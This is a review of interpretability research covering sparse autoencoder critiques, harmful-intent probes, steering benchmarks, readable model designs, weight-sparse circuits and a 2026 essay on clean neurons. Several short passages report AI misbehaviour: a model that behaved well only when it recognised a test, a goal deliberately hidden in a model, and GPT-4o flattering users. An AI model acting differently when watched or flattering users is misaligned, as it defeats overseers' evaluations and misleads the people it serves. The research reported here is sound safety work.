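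Lee Sharkey, one of Leask's co-authors, had also worked on the paper that claimed to resolve superposition, so one of the method's early developers helped limit what researchers claim for it. Later critics, such as Korznikov and colleagues, overstate the result when they cite it as showing that SAEs "fail to faithfully represent true model computations". An Einstein feature can describe a model's activity accurately without being its smallest part. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

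## Sparse autoencoders: do they help with practical tasks?

Researchers can also judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by whether they are useful, without settling whether their features are real. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. In March 2025 the team announced that it was making this work a lower priority, partly because SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

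### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the experiment in a forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to detect whether a user intended harm. A good classifier should flag a harmful request even inside a jailbreak, but not a prompt that only asks how many words a harmful sentence contains. They trained on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 others, from different collections, for a harder test. The test prompts used new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence in capitals.

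The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE probe does the same with the activations f of only k chosen features:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad p_{\text{SAE}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in I} v_i f_i(h) + c\Big), \quad |I| = k$$

w and v are the learned weights, I is the set of chosen features, b and c are constants, and σ turns the total into a probability. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to perform better on familiar data. They expected the SAE probe to perform better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

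The team scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fitted it well, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

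In another test, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some information the task needed.

The comparison with a probe matters because an SAE calculates its features from the same hidden state that the probe uses, so it can't add information. It can only help by steering the classifier towards patterns that are more likely to hold on new data. A feature labelled "requests for weapons" might be easy to understand and activate on the right prompts, yet a company that already had the probe might catch no more harmful requests by adding the feature.

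The experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the baseline already scored 0.999. Smith and colleagues also couldn't tell why the SAEs did worse. The dictionary might lack the right features, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses.

The SAEs had also exposed a flaw in the data used to train the linear probe that beat them. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could separate the two sets using punctuation. The team fixed this and similar faults before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data.

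Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but said these alone did not justify a change of direction. They also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They decided to stop prioritising basic SAE research "for the moment", kept SAEs as one tool among several, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

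### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The study was not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

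Kantamneni and colleagues designed the comparison around a practitioner who can choose among methods. The practitioner first tries five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and a small neural network, and picks whichever does best on validation data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's final choice did better on separate test data. This prevents the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

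With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by providing as few as two training examples or by making one answer much rarer than the other. The practitioner now chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still didn't improve. Validation scores would be a poor guide when training data is mislabelled or test data is unfamiliar, so for those two cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

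A feature can detect something narrower than its label suggests. One feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences but 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. It didn't activate at all on the French phrase, so it had detected an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier success. In 2024 a team at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. That team took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while most probes use only the last token. Its baseline took the highest value of each raw dimension in the same way, which works poorly because single dimensions seldom mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens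 to draw on:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

where x_t is the hidden state at token t, q determines how much weight the token gets, and v measures the evidence there. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the ordinary baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the stronger baseline brought it down to 8.7%.

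Their conclusion that the earlier advantages are "illusory" is too strong, since they didn't have Anthropic's dataset and admit that it might be one of the exceptions. Their abstract also understates one result. They used a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences to discover apparent labelling errors in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. They then found that logistic regression could expose such errors too, and they call the results similar in the abstract. But the single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled. It did no better overall, so it must have made more mistakes on the other sentences.

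In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers said their results had become "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. They wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### Steering and AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. Anthropic demonstrated it in 2024 with a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, but did not compare the result with asking the model to mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. It tested SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, both for steering and for detecting the concepts in text.

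One of their simplest baselines, the difference in means, needs only example texts with and without a concept:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

Adding v to the activations steers towards the concept, and measuring how far an activation points along v detects it.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

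$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. A model that raves about bridges and ignores the question therefore gets nothing. The average results over both models were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
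| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows help distinguish between a dictionary that lacks a suitable feature and one that has it under a misleading label. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not. The improvement in detection means the dictionary often contained a suitable feature under a misleading label. Even then, detection was barely better than that of a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's internals.

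Wu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts had worked on distributed alignment search, a rival approach, and the paper promotes its own method. But prompting beat that method at steering too. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage, so it isn't surprising that SAEs lost. Still, someone who wants to control a chatbot has little reason to use an SAE if they can simply write a prompt.

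ICML published both AxBench and the sparse-probing study in 2025, under a new policy of making the reviews of accepted papers public. The probing researchers' own post is still the clearest public account of how either paper's claims changed.

### What the tests leave out

Marks doubts that probing tests the main claims for SAEs. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results with the team, he argued that if a method that ignores a model's internal concepts beats SAEs, the result counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. A team member replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, the team member said, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

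Marks sees more promise in tasks that lack suitable labelled data. In one of his experiments, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. His team reduced this bias by removing the SAE features related to gender, without needing texts labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that SAEs could help where no such shortcut exists.

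The best evidence for SAEs comes from discovery, where researchers don't know in advance what to look for. One group studying why models hallucinate came across features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these features made the model hallucinate answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or say "I don't know" to easy ones. A linear probe could have detected the same distinction, but only if someone had first thought to look for it.

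Other successes are less clear. SAEs helped researchers find a goal that colleagues had deliberately hidden in a model, but Marks notes that an ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well. SAE classifiers have outperformed rivals at spotting personal information, but not when tested only on English text. Newer types of SAE have improved some scores, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types, the upward trend in probing performance was not statistically significant.

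### A public change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, told Wiblin in a July 2025 podcast interview that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In December his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Nobody knew how to translate a lower reconstruction error into a claim about what SAEs could do. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task, trying simple methods such as prompts and probes first, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

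Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved impeccably when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it. The DeepMind team warns in a footnote that such a direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

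The new standard makes overclaiming easier to spot, because readers can more easily check whether a method beats prompting than whether a feature is real. But a method can succeed without explaining how the model works, as model editing had already shown. The team accepts this and says that partial understanding is often enough. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, whose practical value nobody can predict. Another, who had long been sceptical of the field, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" but thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly".

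Potts had answered a broader criticism in August 2025, that interpretability had not improved AI systems, by listing cases in which it had. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new way of inspecting an image classifier to design a better one. He also credited interpretability with many improvements that came from informal study of how networks behave. Those improvements support his case for analysis in general more than for the specialised methods that sceptics had in mind.

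Potts conceded that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term, while investing in interpretability for the longer term.

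### The argument in 2026

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that poor labels and poor feature choices had hurt SAEs' performance. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched its SAE features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They then kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each one.

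On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their old labels still scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the new result is consistent with the old one. The new result suggests that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that labelled data can help find them.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run it on their own concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. There is evidence that the features improved as well, because SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas randomly chosen features had lagged far behind. But prompting still scored higher overall, so the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple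 baselines" doesn't hold for prompting, the simplest baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

Potts responded in June with *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song that mocks SAEs in one verse and his own causal methods in the next. He argues that researchers informally supervise SAEs, which are promoted as needing no labels, by adjusting the set-up until the features they expect appear and by choosing training data that favours certain outcomes. He estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs used in most of these studies, would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing for training alone, and says that thousands of small supervised classifiers would cost less than one large SAE. He also admits that researchers who use causal methods like his often try interventions at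 every possible place in a model, which makes spurious findings more likely.

Potts also complains that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until prominent insiders expressed doubts, after which opinion became too negative. The DeepMind post did have far more influence than a typical negative result. But Smith and colleagues cited AxBench among their reasons for changing course only two months after it appeared, so in this case outside criticism did influence insiders.

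## Models designed to be readable, and what the readability costs

Researchers can train a model whose own units are readable, instead of fitting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a finished model. Some who have done this say their model performs as well as an ordinary one. Whether that is true depends on which ordinary model they compare it with and on whether they measure prediction loss, parameters or computing power.

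### Mixtures of experts

Several of these designs build on the mixture of experts, which developers already use to make large models cheaper to run. It replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$\hat y = \sum_j \omega_j f_j(x)$$

where f_j(x) is the output of expert j, and the weight ω_j is zero for every expert that the router didn't pick. Such a layer has room to give each concept its own unit, and because few units are active at once, they should interfere less with one another.

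In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) objected that SAEs had compromised the performance of language models. They instead built up to 262,144 tiny experts into each layer. On the project's web page, dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), they promise monosemantic experts "while maintaining model performance". They trained models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, but the page gives no baseline for the performance claim.

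In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, a rival group, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), tested both halves of the claim on a small scale by training eight-layer models on records of chess games. (This is not the Yang who studied ROME's collapse.) Chess is convenient because the board position has known properties for units to represent. Coverage measures how well the best unit for each board property detects it, and reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the position. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

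| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch, a standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, the group's own design | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet maintained its performance but was less readable than the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues concluded that many claims of improved interpretability "lack strong empirical support". The test may be unfair to Monet, because dmis-lab claims that whole experts specialise, while the chess scores measure the hidden units inside them. Still, ICLR accepted Monet and ICML accepted MoE-X in the same year, so two assessments of Monet that are hard to reconcile both passed peer review.

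MoE-X differs from Switch in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to zero, and its router favors the experts that will have the fewest active units. These changes greatly improved reconstruction but barely affected coverage. Almost all of the coverage gain over GPT-2 came from using a mixture of experts, which Switch also does.

The MoE-X abstract claims "a perplexity better than GPT-2". On one collection of web text, the smaller MoE-X scored 19.42 and GPT-2 scored 22.83 (lower is better), but MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token to GPT-2's 124 million. Switch is a fairer baseline because it is the same size as MoE-X. The smaller Switch did better than the smaller MoE-X on three of four text collections, and the larger versions of the two models each did better on two, so the extra readability came with a small loss in performance.

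The claim that MoE-X surpasses SAEs also depends on which models are compared. On ordinary text, the small MoE-X only matched an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and doing better required a model with 555 million active parameters. Yang and colleagues also credit MoE-X with "perfect fidelity" because using it involves no reconstruction, but reading an ordinary model's neurons involves none either.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, compare their readable model with an ordinary dense model and a standard mixture of experts. Each expert in their model writes to its own fixed position in the layer's output, so no two experts overlap. After training on 10 billion tokens, the model had a loss of 2.417, slightly better than the 2.452 of the dense model, which used almost the same computation per token. The standard mixture reached 2.22 with 3.3% more computation. The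 readable design therefore seems to lose no performance relative to the dense model, but its perplexity is about 22% higher than the standard mixture's.

To measure readability, Mankash and colleagues had a language model label each output position, as researchers do for SAE features, and scored how much better each label fitted its own position than other positions. Their model scored 0.523, compared with 0.489 for an SAE trained on the dense model, 0.375 for the dense model itself and 0.268 for the standard mixture. Mankash and colleagues devised this score themselves and applied it to only one trained model of each kind.

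The standard mixture came last here, which is odd because Switch had scored better than the dense model in the chess test. This is probably because Mankash and colleagues examined the layer's output, where the contributions of different experts add together, while Yang and colleagues examined units inside the experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a study of twelve models, found, in line with the chess result, that units inside mixtures of experts tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when few experts are active. Developers adopted this design for efficiency, so the readability of these units may require no further trade-off, but it doesn't extend to every part of the model.

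### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did not claim that making models readable had no drawbacks. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

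They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node i a switch m_i, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. A node here is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit. Pruning replaces the activation a_i of a removed node with its average over the training data, and looks for the switches that minimise a combination of error and size:

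$$a_i' = m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i, \qquad \min_m \Big[L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i\Big]$$

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra node in the circuit. For most comparisons, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Removing a circuit's few nodes badly damaged the full model's performance on the task. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

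A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and that stray brackets in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both changes caused the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in the whole model before pruning, and even in dense models of similar ability. These results support the explanation better than a low task loss does, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find the circuit.

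The broader claims are less well supported. In the introduction, Gao and colleagues promise circuits that "we can fully understand even at the lowest levels of abstraction", but they interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple. They are "confident" about the first and "reasonably confident" about the second, and describe the third as partly interpretable. They write in the main text that replacing the other nodes' values with their averages verifies that the circuits are faithful, but concede in an appendix that the circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", the stricter test that had lowered the score of the GPT-2 circuit.

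Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size doesn't reflect this, because it compares models with equal loss rather than equal computing power. Some of the extra computing is hard to avoid, since graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow when the nonzero ones are scattered. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao wrote that the method "comes at a terrible cost" and that having to train new models was a downside, tolerated because the method makes the circuits so clean.

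One way to work around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When Gao and colleagues changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

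### The replication

In February 2026, jacob_drori published a replication on LessWrong, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. OpenAI had released its models, its pruned circuits and some code, but Drori wrote a new version of the pruning program and trained new models, with only two layers, on simple English stories instead of Python. The three tasks were to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he"; to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", a simplified form of the indirect-object task; and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

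The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits matched what the models were actually doing.

The first used a nonsense task, in which the model had to end the sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But since the method can find a circuit for a made-up rule, a low loss alone doesn't show that the model follows the rule.

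Drori looked at how one attention head found the name. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends to every word equally. This still works because the remaining nodes respond almost only to names. The pruned circuit therefore leaves out the step in which the full model locates the name.

Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. In the pruned punctuation circuit, one node detects questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence was a question. Another node responds to male names before pruning and female names after it. Drori gives three such examples, which shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

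The last test is the most convincing. Drori pruned one model using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names are of the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that had learned the wrong rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

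### Why a smaller circuit can be less faithful

Pruning selects for circuits that are small and get the right answers, but it doesn't test whether they get them in the same way as the model. Suppose the real mechanism has ten nodes and adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A one-node shortcut adds 2, and another node cancels it by subtracting 2. The full model's score is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the shortcut has no net effect. Pruning can remove the ten nodes and the cancelling one, keep the shortcut and still get a score of 2. The resulting one-node circuit is easy to read but doesn't explain the model's answer.

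One commenter on the post had seen similar problems with another method and suggested letting an adversary choose which of the nodes outside the circuit C to remove:

$$\min_C\ \max_{R \,\subseteq\, M \setminus C} L_{\text{task}}(M \setminus R)$$

Here M is the full model and R is the set of nodes the adversary removes. In the example, the adversary would remove the ten nodes and leave the cancelling one, which reduces the score to 2 − 2 = 0 and exposes the shortcut. The commenter added that the adversary needs some restrictions, because otherwise it can also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

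Drori found that pruning can also give misleading results because of layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the model produces its answer. Pruning leaves less activity, so this step amplifies what remains, and a few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer can seem sufficient. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. The new circuits from one model handled same-gender sentences better, but those from a smaller model did worse, so fixing the rescaling doesn't solve the whole problem.

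Drori departed from the original method by setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The four tests therefore don't show how unfaithful OpenAI's own circuits are. They cast the most doubt on the sixteenfold comparison, which relies on automatic pruning, and less on the bracket circuit, which had correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training sparse models is a mistake.

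The first commenter on the post, apparently one of the original researchers, called it "really cool work" and described the evidence that nodes change their behaviour as "very crisp". They were surprised that zeros had given smaller circuits, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but didn't dispute the main conclusion. Drori proposed finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to meet it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

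ICML included OpenAI's paper in its 2026 programme. The abstract on the conference's website is unchanged since November 2025 and still includes the claim that the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor", so neither the replication nor the conference's reviewers had changed the headline claims. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), avoids pruning to a single task and uses a language model to test whether people can understand individual weights across all the training text. This is a sensible response to the finding that a part can seem to have one role in a pruned circuit and another in the whole model.

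## The 2026 claim that neural networks are already clean

Researchers who redesign models to make them readable assume that ordinary models are hard to read. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, rejected this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of nearly 26,000 words. He argued that a network's own neurons are its "legible building blocks", and that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The essay claims that networks can be interpreted without being redesigned. Cammarata was also correcting himself, because he had helped to produce that evidence.

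### The cat, the car and the dogs

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Cammarata studied at OpenAI with Chris Olah. In *Zoom In* (2020), they and four colleagues described a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Cammarata calls it the most famous polysemantic neuron, and it often appears in popular explanations such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

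Superposition seemed to explain why a network would have such a neuron. A network with more concepts than neurons has to share neurons between them, and unrelated concepts can share one with little interference because they seldom appear in the same picture.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show superposition at work. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. As a simplified example, suppose that a car raises the activation d of each of ten dog neurons by 1, while a dog of a particular breed raises just one of them by 5. A later neuron could compute the average

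$$r = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i$$

which is 1 for the car and 0.5 for the dog. A threshold between the two values would then detect cars. The circuit mattered more to the theory than the neuron did, because a neuron can respond to cats and cars for many reasons, whereas the circuit seemed to show a network deliberately (so to speak) hiding one concept among unrelated ones.

### A second look at InceptionV1

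Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. This is plausible, but almost any two objects have some shape in common, so finding one after the fact is weak evidence. A better test would measure the neuron's response to V shapes without cats or cars, and to cats and cars from angles that hide the V. The explanation also has to account for the response to cat legs in the original description.

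Cammarata's stronger argument about the circuit is that "nothing reads that combination". If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it, as in the example above. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. His account removes the circuit as evidence for superposition, but it is weaker evidence that no such circuits exist, since nobody knows how hard other researchers looked for one.

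Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on weak interpretability tools and faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow". In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, a network of the same size should still have contained them.

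He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were correct, the smallest networks would combine the most unrelated concepts. Instead, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. These experiments are the best evidence in the essay, because they tested a definite prediction of superposition and it failed. But they concern an image classifier. Unlike a language model, it learns to sort photographs into named categories, so its later neurons can be expected to resemble things people can name.

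Cammarata also retrained the original design, because a readable new network doesn't show that the old one was readable. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and reports that they were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory", a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

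Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call those inputs unrelated, so watching it develop during training provides evidence that the finished network doesn't. But a series of small, sensible steps can lead far from the starting point. Cammarata argues that why things share a neuron matters much more than how many things share it. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn, but anyone using a neuron to monitor a model also needs to know everything that might activate it.

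### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

The essay's most quoted figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand roughly 2% to 4% of them.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many current language models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two numbers calculated from the hidden state x:

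$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first number acts as a gate that is almost closed when g·x is very negative. The second number can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a_i times a fixed direction w_i to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

Counting poles separately makes sense, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and those neurons could still have a different job at each pole. (Some neurons do most of their work at one pole, which would make the difference smaller.)

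The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Only a low threshold would count these related concepts as well as the Titanic. The threshold can be a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation or a percentile, and the choice matters a great deal for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one token in 10,000. The top 1% of tokens then contains 99 weak or inactive cases for every strong one, so a sample of them would make the neuron look much messier than a sample of activations above half the maximum.

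Researchers must also decide what counts as one job, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Automated tools can make a neuron's jobs appear less related than they are. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

When Cammarata considered only strong activations in sets of neurons he had examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were small. By contrast, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron a score of 0 out of 14 in 2023, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed.

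Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and at one point he removed it. He put a rough number back because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. Informal review of the essay therefore helped keep the figure that is easiest to quote out of context.

### From working hypothesis to news

At the top of the page, Cammarata labels the essay "informal" and a "working hypothesis", but he doesn't qualify the title or the line below it, "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". He should have softened both to match the label.

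Press coverage mostly repeated the essay's claims. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported praise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from an OpenAI researcher who called the essay a "major moment in scientific history". The headline of Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, published the day after the essay, says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but Cammarata had reported that figure for the last layer of one retrained image classifier. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) says he helped "prove" that AI was a tangled black box, but one odd neuron and one circuit did not prove that.

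The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Neither Goodfire, which published the essay, nor Altman, its most prominent admirer, was therefore a disinterested judge of it, though this doesn't make the essay wrong.

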